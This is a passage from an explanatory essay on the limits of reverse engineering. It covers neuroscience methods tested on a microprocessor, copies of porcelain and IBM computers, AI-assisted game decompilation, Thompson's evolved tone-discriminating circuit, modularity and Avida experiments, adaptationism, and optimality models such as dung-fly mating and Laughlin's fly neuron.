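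Other methods did little better. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into several "types", one of which consisted mostly of transistors that store information. The types partly matched the transistors' roles, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting was far from explaining how the chip works. Jonas and Kording found many measurements that looked strikingly like those from brains, but none led to the engineer's description of the chip. They had complete data on every transistor, so collecting more would not have helped.

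Jonas and Kording conclude that present methods may not lead to an understanding of brains, however much data neuroscientists collect. But their discussion suggests that the choice of experiments was partly to blame. Starting a video game uses many of the processor's abilities at once, and they say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetical operation. They say neuroscientists have the same trouble, because it is very hard to find a behaviour that uses only one ability of the brain.

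The level of description also matters. An engineer would explain the processor mostly in terms of registers and adders, and hardly mention individual transistors. Jonas and Kording anticipate the objection that they looked at the wrong parts, and accept that disabling something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate the functions. They deny that this would amount to understanding, because locating a function is only the first step towards knowing how the system performs it.

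The standard neuroscience methods also differed from those of the professionals whom Votipka and colleagues watched. A reverse engineer who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder would feed it pairs of numbers and check the sums. The neuroscience methods did not start from a guess about what a designer would put in a processor, so they gave researchers no such specific hypothesis to test. It would be useful to know how far people who know what an adder is could get with the same data. If they did well, the problem would be more a lack of good hypotheses about the design than a fault in the measurements. That result would not help neuroscientists much, because they have no established account of how evolution builds brains.

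Others have taken up the idea of testing methods on systems that people already understand. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends it for tinnitus research, and interpretability researchers have tried their tools on neural networks with a known algorithm built in. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that if scientists choose test systems that are easy to describe, they may end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expected, when real networks could be doing something quite different. So a method that works on a 1975 processor may still fail on a brain, although failure on the processor is a strong reason to doubt the method.

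### Copies of porcelain and of computers

An analyst can also try to prove that they understand something by reproducing it. Guest and colleagues discuss attempts to reproduce porcelain and an IBM computer, which had different standards of success.

Europeans were buying large amounts of Chinese porcelain from the sixteenth century and badly wanted to make their own. They tried glass, crystal, soapstone and animal bones. Potters in Florence made a softer imitation in about 1575, but nobody in Europe made true porcelain until the alchemist Johann Böttger did in Saxony in 1708. A few years later a Jesuit missionary, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, sent home two letters describing in detail how the potters of Jingdezhen made theirs.

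Guest and colleagues treat this as a search for a set of ingredients and a method that together give a material with all the relevant properties of the original. Twenty possible ingredients can be combined in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million, and varying the proportions and the kiln temperature adds many more possibilities. Knowing the finished material's properties does little to narrow the search.

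A successful copy does not show how the original was made. In 1794 Josiah Spode produced bone china, which was whiter and more translucent than other kinds of porcelain. It got these qualities partly from the ash of cattle bones. Potters at Jingdezhen in China did not use bone ash, so customers who inferred the Chinese recipe from Spode's would have been wrong.

IBM announced its System/360 range of computers in 1964, and from around 1970 the Soviet Union and its allies built machines that could run the same programs. These machines had to do what IBM's circuits did, but could use different circuits. IBM had made this easier by publishing a manual that defined what each instruction must do. The manual left the internal design open because IBM's own cheap and expensive models had very different circuits. Unlike the potters in Florence, the copyists could therefore check their work against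 a written specification. They also had IBM's software.

Success meant only that the copy gave the same outputs as the original. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) describes this as perhaps the simplest form of reverse engineering. It may be enough for understanding what a system computes, but not how the system computes it.

A part's function is a weak guide to why the part is there. IBM's machines represented letters with an awkward code that the company had developed from its older punched-card codes. The Soviet-bloc copies used a version of that code, adapted for Cyrillic, because IBM's software depended on it. An analyst who compared the machines would find nearly the same code doing the same job, even though the reasons for using it differed.

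Someone can also know the reasons for a design and still be unable to make the thing. Guest and colleagues got the idea for their paper from a television quiz, which mentioned that China made most of the world's ballpoint pens but had to import the tips until 2017 because it could not make them. The purpose of the ball in a ballpoint pen is obvious, but the ball was difficult to make, especially because of the steel.

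### Games that AI rebuilds from the finished program

In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to recover the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. Teams of volunteers used to spend years on a single game. TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* that the work suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check the result against the original. In this generate-and-test process, the agent proposes code, sees exactly where the result differs from the original, and tries again as often as necessary.

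The strictest check is to compile the rebuilt source code with the compiler that the game's developers used and compare the resulting machine code with the original, instruction by instruction. This standard is higher than the one the makers of the Soviet-bloc computers had to meet, because the copy must match the original's internal steps as well as its outputs. An AI system that passes has completely recovered the game's mechanism, at least at the level of machine instructions.

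But compilers normally discard comments and most names, so many different versions of the source code will produce identical instructions. A version with random variable names would pass the check as easily as one with sensible names, yet Ceccato and colleagues' students took two and a half times as long to understand code of that sort. An AI system can suggest sensible names, and its suggestions are often good, probably because it has seen so many programs in training. They should be best where the developers followed common practice, as the programmers in Soloway's experiments did. Finding out whether the names are right would require the developers' source code or recollections, because the automatic check doesn't test names.

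The rebuilt code also doesn't show the developers' reasons. Suppose a game limits its character's fall to 16 pixels per frame, and its floors are 16 pixels thick. The developers may have set the limit to stop the character from passing through a floor between frames, or they may have thought a faster fall looked silly. The rebuilt code will contain the number 16 in either case. A hobbyist can easily change the limit to 40 and play the game. If the character starts dropping through floors, then the limit was preventing this, though the developers may never have noticed.

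## Tests on circuits and programs produced by artificial evolution

Artificial evolution produces designs by generate-and-test, with no designer choosing the parts, so nobody can be asked why a part is there. A computer starts with a population of random or very simple designs, scores each one on a task, and breeds the next generation mostly from the high scorers, with small random changes. The computer can keep a copy of every design, so researchers know exactly what selection rewarded and in what order the parts appeared.

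### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson 1996) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. It used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by changing the contents of a memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours by a simple logical rule, such as AND, and pass the result on. Eighteen bits of memory set each cell's rule and connections, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

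The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, a regular electrical pulse, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal takes a few nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle lasts a millisecond for the 1 kHz tone and a tenth of a millisecond for the 10 kHz tone. The cells therefore had to distinguish intervals about 100,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought impossible.

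Each circuit ran on the real chip and received ten half-second bursts of sound in random order, five of each tone. If *V* is the output voltage added up over a burst, the score was

score = |*k*₁ × (sum of *V* for 1 kHz) − *k*₂ × (sum of *V* for 10 kHz)| / 10

Thompson chose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Even a small difference between the responses to the two tones raised the score. Earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed, presumably because they didn't detect partial progress, as with Simon's safe when the dials don't click.

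Each generation had 50 circuits. The best was carried over unchanged to the next generation, and the other 49 places went to offspring of high-scoring circuits, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. At first the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best one roughly copied its input, and by generation 2,800 the only fault was some rapid flickering in the output during one of the tones. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared at around generation 4,100. The whole run took two to three weeks, mostly because each test took five seconds.

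To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wires and found that only about half the cells had a route to the output. A program then clamped cells at random, fixing each cell's result at a constant value, and kept each clamp unless the score fell. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. The score had not penalised idle cells, so an analyst who assumed that every cell's result served a purpose would have been wrong about most of them.

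The program also made mistakes. Clamping any one of several cells in a corner made too little difference for it to detect, but clamping them all noticeably impaired the circuit. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to see which of these cells mattered.

Some of the 32 cells had no wired route to the output. One of them didn't pass its result to any other cell, yet clamping it made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. An engineer would have ruled out such effects in advance, because designing on paper requires dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how they interact. Artificial evolution doesn't need to do this, because it only has to measure whether a change helps.

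### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and a colleague, Layzell, later studied the circuit in more detail. They warned that an evolved system may have no clear functional decomposition, and proposed asking more precise questions instead. The most important one for an engineer was whether the circuit would keep working, since the tests during evolution had lasted only seconds.

They began by treating the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drawing the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, A, B and C, with several loops in which a gate's output eventually affected its own input. Such loops can oscillate, so the diagram alone couldn't fully explain the circuit's behaviour. But many of the gates were like AND, which outputs 0 whenever one input is 0, whatever the other is. Whenever the circuit's input was high, these gates cut every loop in A and B, which settled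 to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which produced the output, was also steady at these times.

The tones were square waves, which switch between high and low. The high part of each cycle lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Thompson and Layzell found that the output changed only immediately after the input went from high to low, and that a single high pulse was enough to determine the output. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output had the right value for the pulse's length, yet the circuit had apparently been inactive for almost the whole pulse.

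They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. When they connected internal signals to an outside pin one at a time, they saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside, and it found none. A computer simulation of the circuit settled as quickly as the real one, but neither the simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart. The original chip evidently registered the length of the pulse through some physical property that both copies lacked.

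They found another clue in the record of the circuit's evolution, in the first circuit of the run that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell ignored.

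Part A of the final circuit oscillated in a similar way after each pulse. Parts B and C used the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation to produce a steady output, a step that Thompson and Layzell reproduced in simulation. The step depended on the exact delays in the connections leading from A. The puzzling unconnected cells all lay on or next to the path of these connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping those cells. The cells apparently fine-tuned the delays.

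Thompson and Layzell never found out how the pulse's length determined the way A began to oscillate. They ruled out several explanations, including hidden activity in the circuit and the chip's own heat. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance, an unintended store of electric charge somewhere in the chip, slowly filled or emptied during the pulse. They could still answer the engineer's question. Faults were very unlikely to develop over a long period, because every high pulse reset the logic to the same state.

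The analysis was more successful than one might expect from the warning about functional decomposition. The roles of B, C and the cells that adjust the delays are easy to describe, so the difficulty is almost entirely in A. This difficulty is the opposite of the one with General Electric's heavy wire, where an engineer could measure what the wire did but not learn why it was there. We know that Thompson's circuit tells the tones apart because selection rewarded only that, but knowing this did not reveal how the circuit does it.

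### Whether the circuit was a freak

A circuit that uses the quirks of one chip may stop working on another. When Thompson moved the best circuit to a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures it had evolved in. Heating the chip with a light bulb, or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening, shifted the frequencies the circuit could distinguish.

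The manufacturer soon stopped making the chip, and for nearly two decades researchers had no good replacement, because other companies kept the format of their configuration files secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a modern chip whose format outsiders had worked out. They first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency varied by several per cent, from 9.4 to 9.9 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. It gave no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heat greatly raised the evolved oscillator's frequency, then stopped it.

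*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that the tone experiment also succeeded on a modern chip, so artificial evolution can solve the problem on more than one kind of hardware. The evidence from the oscillator suggests that evolved circuits commonly rely on a particular chip when selection takes place on that chip alone.

Thompson proposed selecting circuits by testing each one on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. Whitley and colleagues describe the "Evolvatron", the apparatus he later built to vary the conditions. A circuit that has to work on all ten chips cannot depend on a stray capacitance that only one of them has. This would probably make the circuit easier to analyse, because an analyst could ignore whatever differs between chips. The circuit might still depend on an obscure effect that all the chips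 share.

### Goals that change but share subproblems

Selection on Thompson's chip gave no advantage to circuits with separate parts. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported experiments in which the goal kept changing, but each new goal was a different combination of the same subproblems. One task used a small network with eight input pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as "objects". One goal was to report whether there was an object on both sides, and another was to report whether there was an object on at least one side. Both goals required a left detector and a right detector, and only the final step differed.

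Networks that evolved under such changing goals became modular, meaning that their units formed clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. Networks with a constant goal did not, and they were slower to adapt when researchers gave them a new one. Kashtan's doctoral research extended the result to the folded structure of RNA molecules. In that research, constant goals typically led to highly optimal systems without modules, so a lack of modules is not evidence that selection has optimized a system poorly.

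Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. An even simpler invented example gives the idea. Suppose that a unit's output is *ax* + *by*, where *x* and *y* are inputs and selection can change *a* and *b*. In the first environment *x* and *y* are both 1, and the right output is 1. Any circuit with

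*a* + *b* = 1

is perfect, including one with *a* = *b* = 0.5, which mixes the two inputs. In the second environment *x* is still 1 but *y* is −1, and the right output is still 1, so a perfect circuit needs

*a* − *b* = 1

Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 satisfy both equations, and a unit with these values ignores *y*. If the first environment lasts a long time, mutations that lower *a* and raise *b* by the same amount do no harm, and the separation can disappear. Goals therefore have to change often to keep the parts separate.

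It is unclear how much of the modularity in nature could have arisen this way. Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, but nobody knows how many natural environments change quickly enough, or keep the same subproblems when they change.

### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an explanation for modules that doesn't require a changing environment. An animal has to grow and maintain its nerve fibres and use energy to send signals along them. Selection for wiring that takes fewer resources might produce modules as a by-product.

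They used the eight-pixel task with a constant goal, which was to report whether there was an object on both sides. In 50 runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network classified correctly. In 50 others, it also favoured networks with less wiring, measured by the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. The program took wiring into account only a quarter of the time, so selection for less wiring was weaker than selection for accuracy. Each run had 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

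They measured modularity by a number called *Q*, which compares the share of connections that fall inside modules with the share expected in a random network. In a network with two equal modules, for example, about half the connections would fall inside a module by chance. If 92 per cent do, *Q* is 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
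| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| One unit solves the left problem perfectly and another the right | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median score on the task | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Several controls make it likely that the cost itself caused the effect. The researchers did not get the same effect when they replaced each network's wiring cost with a random number, or when they made mutations that remove connections ten times as common as mutations that add them. The effect remained when they shuffled the positions of the inputs, and when they based the cost on the number of connections instead of their length. After reading a draft of the paper, a different group found that a connection cost also produced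 modules in the design of computer chips.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at almost every combination, including many with high connection costs and no modules, so selection for performance would not favor modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reported a similar result for modules made of smaller modules. Without a connection cost, networks did not evolve this structure even when the task had it.

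These modules resemble the insulated subsystems that human engineers build, but they arose because connections between the networks' left and right sides wasted wire, not because of limited foresight. The separation also made the networks adaptable, but an analyst who took that useful by-product as the reason for the boundary would have been mistaken.

Modules in the wiring are also an imperfect guide to separate functions. Penalising connections raised modularity even on a task that required information from all eight pixels together, though less than on the two-sided task. In 44 per cent of runs on the two-sided task, the left and right inputs did not end up in separate modules. Clune and colleagues' claim that functional modules make evolved networks easier to understand is plausible, but they did not time people analysing the two kinds of network, as Ceccato and colleagues did with obfuscated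 programs.

### Programs with a complete ancestry

Thompson and Layzell used one ancestor to decide where to look, whereas Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, traced every ancestor of an evolved program. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time. Programs that run faster leave more copies. The first program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

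The researchers rewarded programs with extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks the positions where they agree. The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, along with instructions for moving the results around.

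When simpler operations also earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 did, even though these populations tried more different programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The researchers also withdrew the rewards for each simpler operation, and for each pair of them, in turn. EQU still evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once in every case. So the evolution of EQU depended on rewards for some simpler operations, but no particular one was necessary.

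In the population that the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Forty-five of the steps were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU was among the most harmful, because it left the program unable to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. But when the researchers reversed that step in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost EQU too. Someone with only the finished program could not have known that this instruction had been seriously harmful when it first appeared.

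The new program had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed its ability to perform EQU. Twenty-two of the 35 were also necessary for simpler operations. Dennett expects this kind of overlap in evolved things, and it makes it hard to say what an instruction is for. Selection first kept some of these instructions because they helped with an easier task, and later also because programs that lost EQU left far fewer descendants. An analyst would need the history to distinguish why an instruction first spread from why it was later kept.

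Avida also lets researchers test what a mutation was selected for, by calculating how it would have fared without the reward for EQU. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 would have been harmful without the reward, mostly because they damaged other operations. These 20 clearly spread because of EQU. The other three would have been beneficial anyway, so other effects also favoured them.

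Blanking out one instruction at a time can miss parts, as clamping did on Thompson's chip. By this test, one evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the 19 in the shortest version the researchers could write. But the program had backups for some of its parts, so when one was blanked out, another could do its job.

### A program read instruction by instruction

*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) explains how an evolved program works. The programs moved along paths of food and could sense cues to turn left or right. In most populations, they stepped off the end of the path before stopping, since they could detect the end only by leaving the path. Programs in one of the 50 populations did better, turning back before the end on paths with right turns.

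The researchers found that the program was counting its steps. A loop of 16 instructions added 1 to a counter after each step, starting from 1, and ended when the counter reached 128. The loop got the number 128 from an instruction that reads its own position in the program, which happened to be 128. The number was not written anywhere in the program. Around generation 9,600, a mutation had inserted an instruction before the loop, which moved the position-reading instruction to 128. The right-turn paths used during evolution had 127 steps after the third turn, which is probably why the new position was so successful.

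The test removed instructions one at a time and measured whether the program could still reproduce, not how well it navigated. In this loop, the instruction that adds 1 seemed necessary on paths with left turns but unnecessary on paths with right turns, where the program counts its steps. A record of every operation showed why. On left-turn paths the same loop counts rotations, and without that instruction the program gets stuck in the loop and never reproduces. On right-turn paths the damaged program soon leaves the path, but the loop ends for another reason and the program can still reproduce.

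It would be a mistake to study the loop in isolation, as an engineer might study a car radio on a bench, because an instruction added anywhere before the loop would change how far the program walks. This is true even though the loop looks like a module, since it is compact and has a job that one can name.

### What makes an evolved system readable

Avida does not penalise programs for length alone, and it gave no reward for keeping functions separate. Even so, Grabowski and colleagues could explain their program fully, while Thompson and Layzell could not explain their circuit. The main difference was that every Avida instruction has an exact definition and a computer can record everything the instruction does, whereas cells on a chip can also influence each other through physical effects that no diagram includes.

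A penalty on connections reduces only the interactions that pass through them. In the simulations by Clune and colleagues, units could affect each other only through connections, so the penalty applied to every interaction. On Thompson's chip, it would have discouraged unnecessary wires but not the influence of cells that had no wires to the output. Selection is therefore most likely to produce parts that an analyst can study separately when the parts have few hidden ways to affect each other, and when either interactions are penalized or goals change in ways that reuse the same subproblems. Selection for performance alone is a good reason to expect that a system works, but a much weaker reason to expect that each part has its own function.

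Brains appear to meet the first condition, since several studies suggest that the total length of wiring in nervous systems is close to the minimum. Brains meet the last condition less well, because neurons also affect one another through chemicals that spread beyond their direct connections.

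## Tests on living organisms

Avida can store every ancestor of a program, but biologists who ask why an animal has some part usually have only living animals and perhaps a few fossils. They can nearly always think of a use for the part. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that many biologists accepted a use just because it sounded plausible.

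The spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice are the tapering triangular spaces between the round arches that support a dome. Any dome resting on round arches leaves these spaces, whether or not the architect has a use for them. In St Mark's, each space holds a mosaic that fits it so well that a visitor might think the architect made the space for the picture. Gould and Lewontin thought that many features of organisms are by-products, as these spaces are.

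They also objected to how biologists divided organisms into traits. They argued that the human chin, which looks like a part, is only a result of how two regions of the jaw grow. If so, there may never have been selection for chins, and a biologist who rejects one use for the chin and looks for another will never discover this.

Gould and Lewontin described five alternatives to explaining a trait directly as an adaptation. In the first, the trait spreads by chance, without selection. The other four involve selection in some way, for instance when a trait spreads because it is linked to a useful one. Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that these alternatives are all ultimately based on selection, and that a careful adaptationist would consider them anyway.

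The dispute is much older than the 1979 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces parts of it to the nineteenth century and its modern form to R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright. Fisher treated selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve, and Wright disagreed.

### Three claims about adaptation

In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) argues that the two sides often talk past each other because "adaptationism" can mean any of three things:

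- *Empirical adaptationism* is the claim that selection is so powerful, and useful variation so plentiful, that biologists can largely predict how organisms will evolve from selection alone.
- *Explanatory adaptationism* is the claim that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for evolutionary biology to explain, and that selection explains it.
- *Methodological adaptationism* is advice to biologists to start by looking for good design, even if they end up finding none.

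None of these views implies any of the others. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Richard Dawkins accepts the explanatory claim and rejects the empirical one. Dawkins isn't troubled by the theory that most genetic changes spread by chance, since nobody thinks those changes produced eyes. George Williams often explained traits by selection but wanted biologists to call something an adaptation only when they had to. Much of Gould and Lewontin's criticism doesn't affect someone who accepts only the explanatory claim, because they attacked the empirical claim and the methodological advice.

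Methodological adaptationism could be good advice even if selection is often weak. Constraints on evolution can be hard to observe directly, but a biologist who knows what the best design would be can see how the real design differs from it, and the difference may be a clue to the constraint.

Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, replies that the three claims are logically separate but that people don't defend them separately. The question "Why did this trait evolve?" could mean "Why did it evolve rather than the other variants that existed?" or "Why did it evolve rather than variants that never arose?" Selection may completely answer the first question, but it can't answer the second. So someone who says without qualification that selection explains the trait has already decided that the first question is the one that matters. Similarly, looking for adaptations first may be a good way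 to find them, but it is the best way to begin research only if adaptations are what researchers most need to find. Novick concludes that all adaptationists depend on the explanatory claim, considers that claim indefensible, and would like biologists to abandon adaptationism.

This is partly a dispute about what counts as adaptationism. Novick allows that biologists can, at least in principle, test whether selection explains why one trait won out over competing variants. That is enough for someone who wants to know what a wing is for. Novick's point about questions is still useful to them, because selection may explain why the nerve to a giraffe's larynx works as well as it does, but explaining why it takes such a long route requires knowing which routes never arose.

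### How to build an optimality model

An optimality model turns a claim about what a trait is for into a testable prediction. The biologist specifies a set of options, a quantity that the best option maximises, and constraints that limit the options or determine each one's drawbacks. The biologist then calculates which option is best and measures what the organism actually does.

Every such model needs constraints. Novick points out that without them the best way for an animal to move would be teleportation, so it makes no sense to call a trait optimal without saying what it is being compared with. In an example Novick takes from Lewens, an animal runs on its hind legs and would do best with long hind legs and short front ones. But its development can only make all four legs long or all four short, and selection favours four long ones. The animal is optimal if the model includes only the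 two combinations that development can produce, but not if it includes all four combinations of front and hind leg length.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed using such models to test empirical adaptationism. For each trait, researchers would compare a model that includes only selection with one that adds other influences, such as chance or genetic constraints. Selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait if the simpler model predicts it about as well as the other and fits all individuals in the population equally well. Empirical adaptationism is true if selection is a sufficient explanation of most traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an extensive search of the literature found only four papers with the necessary measurements, two of which Orzack had co-written.

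Godfrey-Smith suggests adding a second comparison, between models of similar complexity. One model might describe selection in great detail, while the other describes it roughly and includes some facts about development. This would be fairer, because a model with more adjustable numbers usually fits the data better whether or not it is right.

### How long a dung fly should mate

Geoffrey Parker's work on yellow dung flies is a standard example of an optimality model. Males wait around fresh cowpats, where females come to lay eggs. A female usually already carries sperm from earlier matings, and the longer a new male copulates with her, the more of it he displaces. Parker measured this by mating each female with one normal and one sterilised male and counting the eggs that hatched. A male gains many more fertilised eggs from the first few minutes of copulation than from the last few. But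 staying longer delays his search for another female, and searching for a female and then guarding her while she lays takes an average of 156 minutes.

The options are copulation times, and the quantity to maximise is the number of eggs fertilised per minute. If a male who copulates for *t* minutes fertilises a share *g*(*t*) of a female's eggs, his rate is

*g*(*t*) / (*t* + 156)

Parker calculated that the best time was about 41 minutes. An invented curve with roughly the right shape, *g*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.0635*t*), has its best time in the same place and shows how the trade-off works:

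| Minutes of copulation | Share of eggs fertilised | Minutes per female, in total | Clutches fertilised per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 176 | 0.245 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 192 | 0.281 |
| 41 | 0.93 | 197 | 0.282 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 216 | 0.272 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 256 | 0.234 |

Real male dung flies copulated for about 36 minutes on average. This is fairly good evidence that the trade-off matters, because fertilising nearly every egg would take much longer. An explanation that didn't involve selection might also be true, but saying that dung flies are built that way doesn't predict 36 minutes rather than 10 or 90.

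The five-minute gap is harder to interpret. On the invented curve, stopping at 36 minutes instead of 41 reduces a male's success by only about 0.5 per cent. But chance outweighs a disadvantage that small only in populations of about 100 breeding animals or fewer, and dung flies are common, so the model probably leaves something out. Later work by Parker and others took account of the males' size. Large males displace sperm faster, so they should need less time, and they do copulate for less time than small ones.

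The two sides of the dispute would treat the gap differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes empirical adaptationists as rejecting a model that fails and building another one based on selection, whereas their opponents allow that the failure may be evidence against selection. Neither response is unreasonable after one small discrepancy. An average that matched the prediction exactly wouldn't have settled the matter either, since males could average 41 minutes even if half of them stopped far too early and half far too late.

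### A neuron that matches its surroundings

In *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, Laughlin (1981) tested a prediction about a whole curve rather than a single number, using neurons that receive signals from the light-sensitive cells in a fly's eye. These neurons respond to contrast, which is how much brighter or darker something is than its background. Each neuron's voltage has a limited range, and noise hides small differences in voltage, so the neuron has only a limited number of distinguishable responses to cover all the contrasts a fly encounters.

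Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, explains the relevant result from information theory. If a signal has a fixed number of possible values and there is no noise, it carries the most information on average when all the values occur equally often. If value *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ*, the average information in bits is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

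Suppose that a fly's neuron had four possible responses to eight levels of contrast, from darkest to brightest, and that middling contrasts were the most common. An even scale would assign two levels to each response. A matched scale would instead divide the contrasts so that the neuron gave each response a quarter of the time.

| Contrast | Share of the scene | Share at or below this contrast | Response, even scale | Response, matched scale |
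|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 1/16 | 15/16 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1/16 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

On the even scale, the four responses have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and carry an average of 1.81 bits. On the matched scale, each has a probability of 1/4, and the average is 2 bits. The matched neuron responds identically to contrasts 1 and 3, but this seldom matters because both are uncommon. It responds differently to contrasts 3 and 4, which share a response on the even scale.

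With many more responses, the matched scale becomes a smooth curve. At each contrast, the neuron's response, as a fraction of its full range, should equal the fraction of contrasts in the surroundings that are at or below that contrast. That fraction is the cumulative distribution in the table's third column, so the curve is steepest where contrasts are most common. Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes, recorded from the neurons, and found that their response curve approximately matched the cumulative distribution.

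Laughlin derived the shape of the predicted curve from scenery, so it could not have been adjusted to suit the neuron. This makes the match more impressive than if the curve had relied on a few convenient assumptions. Still, the neuron's function may not be to carry as much information as possible. *Bayesian efficient coding* treats this as one goal among many, and other goals can require different codes. For instance, if failing to notice a rare, very dark shadow could get a fly eaten, the fly might do better with a neuron that gave extra responses to rare contrasts. Atick adds that some repetition in a signal helps to distinguish it from noise, so the code with the least repetition isn't always the best.

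Researchers can also change the surroundings and check whether the neuron's response changes to match. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* describes an experiment on another fly neuron, called H1. Its response curve became shallower and covered a wider range when the stimuli varied more, and became steeper and covered a narrower range when they varied less. A coincidental match between the curve and the scenery would not explain this adjustment. However, the change happens within a single fly, so selection explains at most why flies have neurons that can adjust.

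### A gene network derived from a principle

Laughlin's prediction concerned one type of cell, but in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a set of genes interact. About two hours after fertilisation, a fruit fly embryo has many nuclei but no walls between them. Four genes, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* and *knirps*, are active in different bands along its length, and these bands later determine where the body's segments form. The genes respond to three chemical signals the mother left in the egg, and they also turn one another up or down.

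The amounts of the four genes' products at a point in the embryo indicate where that point lies along its length. Sokolowski and colleagues measured this information in bits, each of which halves the number of possible positions. Their model has a row of 70 nuclei, so identifying every nucleus without error would take about 6 bits. In real embryos the four products provide 4.2 to 4.3 bits, which is enough to specify a position to within about 1 per cent of the embryo's length.

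They used fixed values, measured or estimated, for everything that limits how precise the pattern can be, including the mother's signals, how fast the embryo can make and break down the genes' products, and how many molecules it uses on average. That left more than 50 numbers open, such as how strongly *giant* represses *Krüppel* and how much of *giant*'s product this takes. A computer changed these numbers one at a time, mostly keeping changes that increased the information about position, and finished with gradient descent.

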